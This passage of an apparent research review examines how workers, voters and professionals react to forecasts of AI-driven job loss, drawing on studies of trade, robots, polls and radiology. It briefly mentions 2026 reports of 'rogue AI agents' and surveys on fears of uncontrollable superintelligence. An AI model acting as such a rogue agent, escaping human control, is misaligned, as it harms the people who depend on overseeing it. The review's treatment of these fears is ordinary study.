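Retraining is closer to adaptation than to mitigation, because a course can help Denise whether or not anyone else takes one. The evidence from flood plains on efficacy is therefore more relevant to her than the evidence on emissions. Single action bias may also matter if she updates her CV, feels better, and does nothing else for a year.

Homeowners are more likely to protect themselves when they see other people do it, and this usually does no harm. Among workers, the same influence could send a whole department into one crowded occupation. A qualification, unlike a raised electricity meter, can lose its value when too many people have one. If forty transcriptionists in one town train as medical records specialists and the hospitals there need five, most of them will have wasted their money.

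Bargaining with a hospital over how it introduces software is more like mitigation, since one transcriptionist will achieve very little alone. If she underestimates how many of her colleagues would join a union, as people underestimate support for climate action, an anonymous staff poll with published results might help. Nobody seems to have tried this with workers facing AI.

Austrian households that counted on public flood protection did less to protect themselves. An employer's reassurance may have the same effect, since Denise has less reason to study in the evenings if her manager says her job is safe. But a manager can withdraw that assurance with little notice, whereas people in Fairbourne had decades of warning.

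A homeowner who wants to leave Fairbourne needs a buyer for her house, so a forecast that scares newcomers away costs her money. A worker competes with newcomers, so the same kind of forecast can raise her pay for a while, as it probably did for the teamsters. She can also leave her occupation without finding a replacement, but she will usually leave alone. Newtok's people still have the same neighbours in Mertarvik, but the staff of a transcription department could stay together in a similar way only if the hospital retrained them as a group for other work.

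## Blame, status and political demands

Some workers respond to a threat by demanding protection, as Golin and Rauh's respondents did when they became more interested in unions. They often also look for somebody to blame. Denise could blame the hospital that bought the transcription software, the company that sold it, the government that allowed it, or people who had nothing to do with it, such as immigrants. She may want a union if she blames the hospital, or a closed border if she blames immigrants.

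Researchers have studied the political response mainly through elections in places that lost factory work. A common explanation is that economic change threatens people's work, the threat makes them feel they are losing social status, and they then vote for a party that promises to restore it. The evidence that economic change affects votes is stronger than the evidence that status is the reason.

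### Chinese imports and American elections

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American factories that made the same goods lost business. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured each area's exposure to this competition by the industries it had depended on beforehand. They counted only the import growth that came from China's increased ability to export, because imports can also rise when American demand changes.

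Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Yet exposure had no measurable effect on the Republican share of the vote. Both results can be true if Republicans gained votes in close districts while Democrats gained them in districts that were already safe for them. The estimates for safe and competitive districts fit this explanation but are imprecise, and the 11.8-point difference is only just statistically significant.

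The effect on votes was small in presidential elections, where every county chooses between the same candidates. The more exposed county moved towards the Republican by about 0.9 points between 2000 and 2008, and by about one point between 2000 and 2016. Autor and colleagues calculated that if the growth in Chinese imports had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and the presidency in 2016. But Donald Trump won each of those states by less than a point, so many other small influences could also have decided the election.

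Exposure to imports helped conservative Republicans in places where most adults were non-Hispanic whites. Elsewhere, it raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of place. Autor and colleagues describe theories in which economic loss makes people identify more with an ethnic or national group and less with a class, and politicians then exploit the shift. They also consider a more material explanation, that racial groups were competing for shrinking public funds and each backed the party it saw as its champion. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

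The Republican gains in Congress first appeared in 2010, although imports rose fastest just after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Anger may take years to affect which party people vote for. The financial crisis and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, may also have led people to vote on an old grievance.

### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the person's characteristics, the jobs that existed in the region before robots spread, how automatable those jobs were, and how fast the country adopted robots. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, since someone who lost factory work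 to a robot may now be a security guard.

According to three researchers at Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, a large difference given that these parties averaged about 5% of the vote in the sample. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

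Bekhtiar (2025), in *The decline of manufacturing employment and the rise of the far-right*, found a similar pattern in Austria by comparing 158 local labour markets. Because factories might close in places that were changing for other reasons, Bekhtiar used employment trends in the same industries elsewhere in Europe to isolate the decline that local conditions had not caused. The loss of manufacturing jobs explained about 32% of the rise in the far-right vote between 1995 and 2019. Trade and robots contributed about equally, and immigration seems to have contributed slightly more than the two together.

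That leaves much of the rise to other causes, and Austria's Freedom Party was already winning many votes in the 1980s. But a third is a lot for one economic change to explain, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the far right's success is purely cultural.

### Why status might matter

Workers who lose income turn to radical-right parties even though these parties often promise less redistribution than their rivals on the left. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall think this is partly because of subjective social status, meaning where people place themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top. Using surveys from 20 rich democracies, they found in 2017 that people who placed themselves lower were more likely to support the populist right, and that in many of these countries the subjective status of men without a degree had fallen since 1987. In later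 work on support for radical parties, they argue that political scientists should pay more attention to status and social integration.

People might also feel that they rank low because a party keeps telling them so. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) offers stronger evidence by following individual workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain over time. They did routine work, such as clerical or assembly jobs, which accounts for a quarter or more of employment in rich democracies. Many of them kept their jobs until they retired. Workers who stayed in a shrinking occupation became more attracted to socially conservative and right-wing populist parties, while those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands instead.

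Much like the workers who kept their jobs, people who face a credible forecast of obsolescence still have their wages but expect their occupation to decline while others rise. But Kurer studied a decline that people could see around them, and reading about one in a newspaper may affect them much less. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025) links support for the far right to the risk of unemployment, including the risk to just one member of a household, so fear may be enough to increase that support even when the threatened job is someone else's.

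Status is unlikely to explain all of automation's effect on votes. Anelli and colleagues still found a link between robots and radical-right voting after controlling for status threat, opposition to immigration and traditional values. If robots affected votes only by threatening status, that link should have disappeared. Either automation also affects votes in other ways, such as through lost income, or surveys measure status badly. Bekhtiar also notes that far-right voters in Europe are more likely than other voters to be unemployed, so Kurer's results don't rule out a role for hardship.

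Lost status also doesn't explain why the anger benefits the right. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he and his colleagues suspect part of the reason is the decline of unions, through which many workers used to express economic grievances. They were still collecting data to test this idea.

### Why compensation often fails

Governments usually respond to lost work with unemployment benefits and other transfers, and Kurer concludes that traditional welfare policy may do little to stop right-wing populism. One reason, given the finding about workers who stay, is that unemployment benefits go to people who have lost their jobs, so a clerk who still has hers but fears for her occupation gets nothing from them.

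Money may also be a poor substitute for what people get from work besides pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, expresses this as the income that a person would need to give up her job willingly:

income needed = salary + value of the job besides pay − value of life outside the job besides income

Suppose Denise earns $40,000 a year. She values her colleagues' company and the feeling that doctors rely on her at $10,000 a year, and she thinks she could get $4,000 worth of the same things from friends and volunteering. If she lost her job, she would need $46,000 a year to be as well off by her own reckoning, so she would still be $6,000 a year worse off if the state replaced her whole salary.

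To find out how common this is, Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey. Jacobs asked workers whether they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising to 120%, with benefits such as pensions unchanged. A slight majority said they would leave for 80%, and about three-quarters for 100%. One in five refused even 120%.

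In India, where the online sample was mostly urban and educated, 29% of respondents refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other countries. Low earners (21%) and high earners (22%) refused at nearly the same rate. People's reasons for working mattered more than their income. Of those who valued their work mainly for its own sake, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for pay and benefits.

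The answers of the other four in five are some evidence against the theory that money cannot make up for lost work. Most workers said their full salary would be enough, and many would have accepted less. American unemployment insurance usually pays less than half of a worker's former wage, and in most states it lasts at most 26 weeks. Perhaps compensation has failed to calm voters because there has been too little of it.

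Workers may also prefer protection to compensation for practical reasons. A later government can cut a benefit, and a tariff that saves a factory also saves the shops around it. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports gave more support to protectionist bills, regardless of party. Voters in those districts could reasonably want representatives who tried to address the cause of the job losses, as these members did.

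However, someone who accepts a generous offer chooses to leave an employer who still wanted her, whereas a transcriptionist replaced by software learns that employers no longer need what she does. Jacobs's question therefore probably understates what replaced workers lose. It also asks people to imagine a choice that almost none of them will face.

One result seems to contradict the status account. Workers who cared most about recognition accepted the lowest offers, with a median of 60% of salary among those who accepted any offer, compared with 80% for those who valued the work itself. More than half of the workers who cared most about recognition said they would use the income to start a business or find another job. This explains only part of the difference, because workers with other motives were almost as likely to say so once Jacobs adjusted for their backgrounds. However, the survey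 asked how much people valued recognition, whereas the status account is about people feeling that they are losing it.

Jacobs surveyed each person once, so the links between their answers may have several causes. For example, workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them accepted lower offers. They may have reasoned that a guaranteed income is worth more to someone about to lose their salary, or pessimistic people may both fear AI and undervalue their jobs.

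### Who people think will win and lose from AI

In late 2024, 66% of respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 24% expected it to create more, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). Respondents were slightly less pessimistic about highly skilled workers than about others. Jacobs reports that only 14% of people in Britain expect ordinary citizens to benefit from AI's economic effects.

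When Jacobs asked people about their own jobs, about 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Robots mostly threatened factory workers, who were already drifting away from left-wing parties in several countries. Office workers who fear AI may have quite different political loyalties.

So far there is little sign that fear of AI is moving voters to the right. Jacobs found no significant link between thinking that AI would take one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. But this evidence is limited, because the right-wing or populist group included about half of the respondents. A voter who moved from a mainstream conservative party to a radical one might not be counted as a change.

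Blame seems to depend more on what people expect to happen to their industry than on what they expect for themselves. Workers who thought AI would damage jobs across their industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics, and in Britain they were more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged. This was not true of workers who expected to lose only their own job. Many of them thought AI would be good for employment in their industry, so they had less reason to be angry on its behalf.

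### Why offshoring angers voters more than automation

Voters reward candidates more for promising to protect workers from offshoring than for promising to protect them from automation or AI, according to research that Battiston and colleagues cite. In an American experiment published in 2020, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik described layoffs to participants and varied the cause. Demand for trade protection was highest when the company had moved the work abroad, especially to a poorer country.

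Offshoring gives voters someone abroad to blame and an obvious remedy. Autor and colleagues add that the damage from trade is easier to see because it falls on certain factory towns and especially on less educated men, while technology also affects professionals in rich cities. Colantone points out that import competition has wiped out whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to be thriving. A region that loses jobs to robots may still have a successful factory whose taxes could fund help for the workers it no longer needs.

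Robots seem to have shifted European votes toward the radical right, much as imports did. Voters may feel their losses without knowing the cause, and accept a politician's explanation. These parties campaign mainly against immigration, so workers who lost out to robots may have voted against it.

Voters can more easily see whom to blame for AI than for industrial robots, whose makers few of them could name. A few well-known companies build the leading AI systems, and their executives publicly predict job losses. That could make it easier for campaigners to direct anger at the technology itself.

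### Testing political messages about AI

Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians could benefit from the issue. Between October and early November 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to four groups. Three groups read a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and support for AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

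| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement, which is the one a party campaigning against AI would use, persuaded people that politicians should do something but did not change their own willingness to sign. This makes Battiston and colleagues' conclusion too broad. They conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act, which would explain why parties have avoided it.

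The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs, with the pessimistic one affecting optimists most and the optimistic one affecting pessimists most. Parties usually gain from issues that harden divisions between voters, so AI was an unattractive topic for them in 2024. Of the people who then signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one.

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did, partly because the link appeared only at the end of the survey. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. One speech from a fictional politician is a weak test of what a real party could achieve by repeating a message for years.

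Showing people what AI can do in their own work may have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, in which workers watched videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Like the voters in towns exposed to trade, these workers were more interested in controlling the cause than in compensation.

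### The bill and the lawsuit of 2026

Some American politicians now address the subject. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

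On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026), the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity. An executive's alarming forecast may therefore become evidence against the company.

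Both campaigns blame someone and demand protection, but neither is clearly a case of workers defending their livelihoods. The lawsuit depends on warnings about human survival, and the bill's main target is superintelligence, although a pause would also slow job losses. Polls show widespread unease about the pace of AI, but someone who wants a pause may fear extinction, unemployment or both.

The campaigns also differ from the reaction to robots because they come from the left. Sanders is a socialist, and Public Citizen has spent decades campaigning against corporate power. Office workers' greater fear of replacement may help to explain this. In Jacobs's British sample, workers who valued their colleagues most leaned further towards redistribution if they thought AI would take their job. But nonprofits and members of Congress started these campaigns, so the campaigns are weak evidence of how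 threatened workers will vote. The effect of Chinese imports took nine years to show up in congressional election results. If a reaction to AI took as long after the release of ChatGPT, it would appear only in the early 2030s.

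## How the public has reacted to forecasts about AI

If people respond to AI as they do to other threats, they would worry more about society than about themselves. Moving a predicted date closer would probably have little effect, because making climate change feel nearer does not reliably lead people to act. Even worried people would probably do little unless they could see what to do. Experiments and polls on AI mostly fit these expectations, although there are few experiments and the polls are easy to misread.

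### Telling people when

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts with earlier dates alarm people more. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cost people their jobs, by a date that was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no timeline. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the survey took place in March 2024 and that the text listed professions from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then guessed when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work.

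Shorter timelines did not generally increase worry about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups with a date, taken together, were more worried about unemployment than the group without one, but no keener on any policy. Taken separately, only the 2060 date raised worry by a statistically significant amount. (The university's article also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with this.)

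Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. A more credible date could be more frightening even if it is later, as it should be for someone who gives a 2026 forecast a 5% chance of being right and a 2035 forecast a 40% chance. But 2060 threatened few people's own jobs, since a respondent who was 40 in 2024 would be 76 by then.

Chance could also explain the result. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. If each forecast truly raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation, each had only about a 40% chance of producing a significant result. We would then expect about one of the three to be significant, and the 2026 forecast was as likely as either of the others to be that one.

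This result is from 2024, and the nearest of the three dates has now arrived. Respondents who dismissed it were right that schools and hospitals would still employ teachers and nurses, but less right about software engineers, who now hand much of their work to AI systems. A repeat of the experiment with 2028 as the nearest date would reach people who have seen far more of what AI can do, and might well produce different results.

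An earlier experiment also found that dates made little difference. In June 2018, Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). Some were asked about the next 10 years, others about the next 20 or 50, and others about no particular period, but the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Zhang and Dafoe gave nobody a forecast, so this is weaker evidence about how people react to being told a date.

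### Telling people how many jobs

In May and June 2024, Aoki, Park and colleagues asked full-time workers in the United States and Japan what share of current jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years (*Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, 2025). Some workers then read that a well-known study put the share that AI could replace at 14%, while others read 47%, and everyone guessed again. The analysis covers 2,399 American and 1,726 Japanese workers, all in office, engineering or creative jobs that AI is likely to affect.

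The 47% figure is an old one from Frey and Osborne. Aoki and colleagues knew that both numbers measured exposure to automation, but wrote "replaced" because they thought "exposed" was ambiguous. Their participants therefore reacted to a displacement forecast that the original researchers never made.

Beliefs moved, though not far. For two people with the same first guess, reading 47% instead of 14% raised the ten-year guess by

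33 × 0.11 ≈ 3.6 points in Japan

33 × 0.07 ≈ 2.3 points in the United States

where 33 is the gap between the two numbers, and 0.11 and 0.07 are how far people moved for each point of difference between the study's figure and their own. One-year guesses moved by a point or less. Even for the ten-year guess, 59% of the Japanese and 46% of the Americans did not change their answer at all.

In Japan, 75% of the workers who read the higher number wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. The higher number did not make people significantly more interested in learning about AI in either country. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the Japanese participants had more room to change, since only 31% of them used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans.

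### Why the number worked better than the date

Aoki and colleagues asked workers to answer "about society in general, not about your own work specifically". Workers who have just read a percentage and are asked to give one can move their answer towards it, whereas workers who have read a date and are asked how worried they are about their own jobs must first work out whether the forecast applies to them.

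People also know much more about their own jobs than about the national economy, so they have less reason to defer to an expert there. Americans who felt unsure of their first guess moved their ten-year estimate 0.15 points toward the study's figure for every point of difference, compared with about 0.05 points for those who felt sure. If people are surer about their own prospects than about the economy, a forecast should change their beliefs about those prospects less.

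The number did have some effect on Americans' views of their own work. Those who came to expect more job replacement also expected weaker demand for their current job over the next year, especially if they had a degree. This estimate is shaky because it comes from dividing by the difference between the two groups' one-year beliefs, which was less than a point. Dividing by such a small difference magnifies any chance variation between the groups.

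Whether a forecast is general or specific perhaps matters more than whether it gives a number or a date. After seeing a figure for their own occupation, the most exposed German workers raised their estimate of how much of their job machines could do by about 13 points. Testing this idea would require varying the number, the date and the occupation in the same sample, which no experiment seems to have done.

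In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In *Will AI automation really kill jobs?*, Schieman and Wilson describe a September 2025 survey that presented this forecast to 2,519 Canadian workers without naming Amodei. Of these workers, 16% thought it very likely, 48% somewhat likely, and 36% unlikely.

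Many of the pessimists talked about employers more than about AI. A 63-year-old writer said, "Companies are greedy." Considering employers is a sensible way to judge a displacement forecast, since they decide whom to lay off. Schieman and Wilson had no comparison group, so they cannot say whether reading the forecast changed anybody's mind.

### What people expect, and when

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. For each of six developments, people said whether AI would bring it about and, if so, when. Four of the results were:

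| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. Perhaps they thought a machine could outwit people and still be unable to do some physical jobs. The word "all" probably put many people off, and it affects specialists similarly. In a 2023 survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. Only a quarter of the Swedes invited took part, and those who did may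 have been unusually interested in AI.

Americans have given much earlier dates. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), US adults in 2023 expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, yet respondents expected it three years before human-level AI. Many were probably guessing what the terms meant. Respondents could also answer "never". If the researchers left those answers out of the averages, as they did for a similar question, the difference between American and Swedish expectations is smaller than it looks.

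The public expects AI to replace jobs quickly. The typical respondent in Aoki and colleagues' survey expected it to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five. Indeed Hiring Lab reports ten-year expectations of 30% in Japan and 33% in the United States. Ten per cent of American jobs is about 16 million, and AI had replaced nowhere near that many by the summer of 2025. The researchers excluded anyone who answered 0%, which raised the typical estimate, but many workers were still too pessimistic about the next year.

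In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was advancing faster than they had expected and 8% said slower, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What the polls of 2026 asked

Several polls in 2026 found more Americans negative than positive about AI, but the size of the negative share depends heavily on the answer choices.

In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made people choose between more harm than good and more good than harm, unless they had no opinion. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) had offered a middle answer, "equally positive and negative". In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), more than half of Americans called AI's effect on society mixed.

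| Survey | Subject | Middle answer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Effect on one's daily life | No | 53% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Effect on society over 20 years | Yes | 40% | 16% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Effect on oneself over 20 years | Yes | 31% | 23% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Effect on society today | Yes | 35% | 10% |

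The wording of a question also affects the gap between what people predict for others and for themselves. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans said AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, commented that people seem readier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out. But a person can expect fewer job opportunities overall without worrying that their own job will become obsolete. When Pew asked the same question about society and about the respondent, the gap was 9 points rather than 40.

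AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in late September said AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 8% said it was developing too slowly. The 64% figure was the most widely reported of the autumn, but it does not measure belief in any particular forecast, because people who said "too fast" may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or human survival.

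Quinnipiac asked that month what AI companies should do and offered four options. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points higher than the AP-NORC figure, probably because Quinnipiac asked people to choose a remedy, while AP-NORC asked them to judge the speed of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

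### Forecasts, experience and incidents

Polls that repeat the same question are the best evidence of what changes people's minds, but *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (Our World in Data, 2026) notes that such data are rare. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In between, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Either could have caused the jump. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, while forecasts have multiplied and AI systems have improved greatly.

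Later forecasts may still have had an effect, because a person who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times. Answers to questions about jobs have changed more. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. In trend figures from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share concerned that their own job would become obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

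Fear for one's own job did not rise in the two years after ChatGPT became famous, but it rose by nine points in the following eleven months. Amodei made his prediction in that period. Employers were also hiring fewer junior staff, and the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. The polls cannot show how much each of these contributed to the increase in fear.

Some of the evidence suggests that people's expectations about AI and jobs come from forecasts and news coverage. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities (71% and 73%), although office workers see much more of AI at work. If people mainly drew on their own experience, the two groups should differ. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said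 his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He was imagining self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, which he had not experienced: "I can just see that happening."

Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* found that people were 14 points more pessimistic about AI's future effects than about the changes they had already seen. Change Research takes this as a sign that people accept fear-driven narratives. But someone who has watched the software improve for three years could expect worse effects without having read any forecasts.

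Other evidence suggests that people's own experience shapes their reactions. Adults born in 1997 or later were the most likely to expect fewer job opportunities, at 81% compared with 66% of baby boomers. They use AI more and are the ones applying for entry-level jobs. Hartley and colleagues found more fear among workers who used AI for more hours. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that Americans who used generative AI in their private lives expected it to replace a larger share of jobs than non-users did, by about five percentage points.

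In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) analyzed Pew's December 2022 survey of 5,145 workers. Among those who seldom used AI, people who expected it to have a major impact on workers in general were about 40 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect a major impact on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points. Ford concludes that most workers are comfortable because they have little experience with AI.

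The data are a poor test of that claim. ChatGPT was less than three weeks old at the time, so heavy use must mostly have meant things like voice assistants and recommendations. Ford also counts expecting a "major impact" as concern, though a worker could welcome that impact.

Warnings about dangerous AI became much more prominent in September 2026. Quinnipiac's poll followed reports of rogue AI agents, and Ortutay and Sanders write that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. The poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result for that question, so we can't tell how much the warnings contributed to this concern.

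A comparison over a longer period suggests that politics affects who listens. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups saw the same advances and could hear the same warnings. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and conservatives who trust him may give the warnings less weight. Liberals may also have grown more suspicious of an industry he supports.

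In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interest should normally be more credible than a sales pitch, but a suspicious listener can find another motive for it, such as wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

### Saving, schooling and children

There is very little evidence that forecasts about AI have changed how people live. The clearest sign of a change is the fall in computer science enrolment, but that may be due as much to the weak job market for junior programmers as to any forecast.

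No published study seems to have measured whether forecasts about AI make households save more, and the direction of any effect is unclear. Someone who expects to be laid off has reason to save, but in a model by Aoki and colleagues, households that expect AI to make the economy more productive start spending sooner. If people who fear layoffs save more while owners of technology shares spend more, the average may not change even though both groups have reacted. In Japan, workers who came to expect more job replacement also expected slightly higher inflation, which is a reason to buy things earlier, but the American workers showed no such effect.

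There also seems to be no evidence on whether AI forecasts are leading people to delay having children. It would be hard to collect, because housing costs and many other factors affect that decision. Effects on saving would be easier to study. Researchers could randomly assign forecasts to people, as Menon and Zhang did, and, with their permission, track their bank balances for a year.

People could also respond to a forecast by voting, but many Americans trust neither major party on AI. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that protecting American workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

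## How professionals have reacted to forecasts about their own work

A mathematician can test software on problems she has already solved, whereas a transcriptionist mostly has to take a forecaster's word for what it will do next. The mathematician ought therefore to be better than an outsider at judging whether a forecast is sound. She also has more to lose, because her ten years of specialised training are worth much less in another occupation and much of her standing comes from doing something few other people can.

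Professionals who know how good the software is today may still misjudge how fast it will improve. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, put its ability at "about the level of a contest problem". By May, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous open problem, in about 2050. According to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude a month after Tao's estimate.

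### Radiology

The best-known forecast about a profession erred in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He was not an expert on radiologists' work, but he thought software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten.

Medical students took warnings about AI in radiology seriously. In a survey of 322 Canadian students that Gong and colleagues published in 2019, only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. About one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. In a British survey of 484 students that Sit and colleagues published in 2020, 49% said AI made them less likely to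 consider the specialty.

But a student who was never going to choose radiology can truthfully say that AI makes her less likely to choose it. US radiology training programmes kept filling nearly all their places. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that they offered a record 1,208 posts that year, and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Growing demand for scans explains the rise in both pay and posts, whereas an obsolescence rent could explain only some of the rise in pay.

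Radiologists were also using more AI. In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% used it, compared with 20% in 2018. But interpreting images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's working time, according to Mousa, and some radiologists underuse the software even for that task. Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his forecast had been only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

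A rough calculation shows what his advice could have cost. American programmes take about 1,100 trainees a year, and training lasts about five years after medical school. If they had stopped recruiting in 2017, the first missing specialists would have been those due to qualify in 2022, and by the end of 2026 the country would have been short of

5 × 1,100 = 5,500 radiologists

out of roughly 37,000, or about 15%. Training more could not have filled the gap before the 2030s.

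Hospitals ignored the advice, so it did much less harm than it would have if they had followed it. Some students gave up a well-paid career they would have liked, but other applicants took their places. Britain has a serious shortage of radiologists, but it also has several applicants for each training place, so the shortage is more likely due to the number of places the government funds than to students being scared away. The forecast might have given officials a reason to fund fewer places, though nobody seems to have shown that it did.

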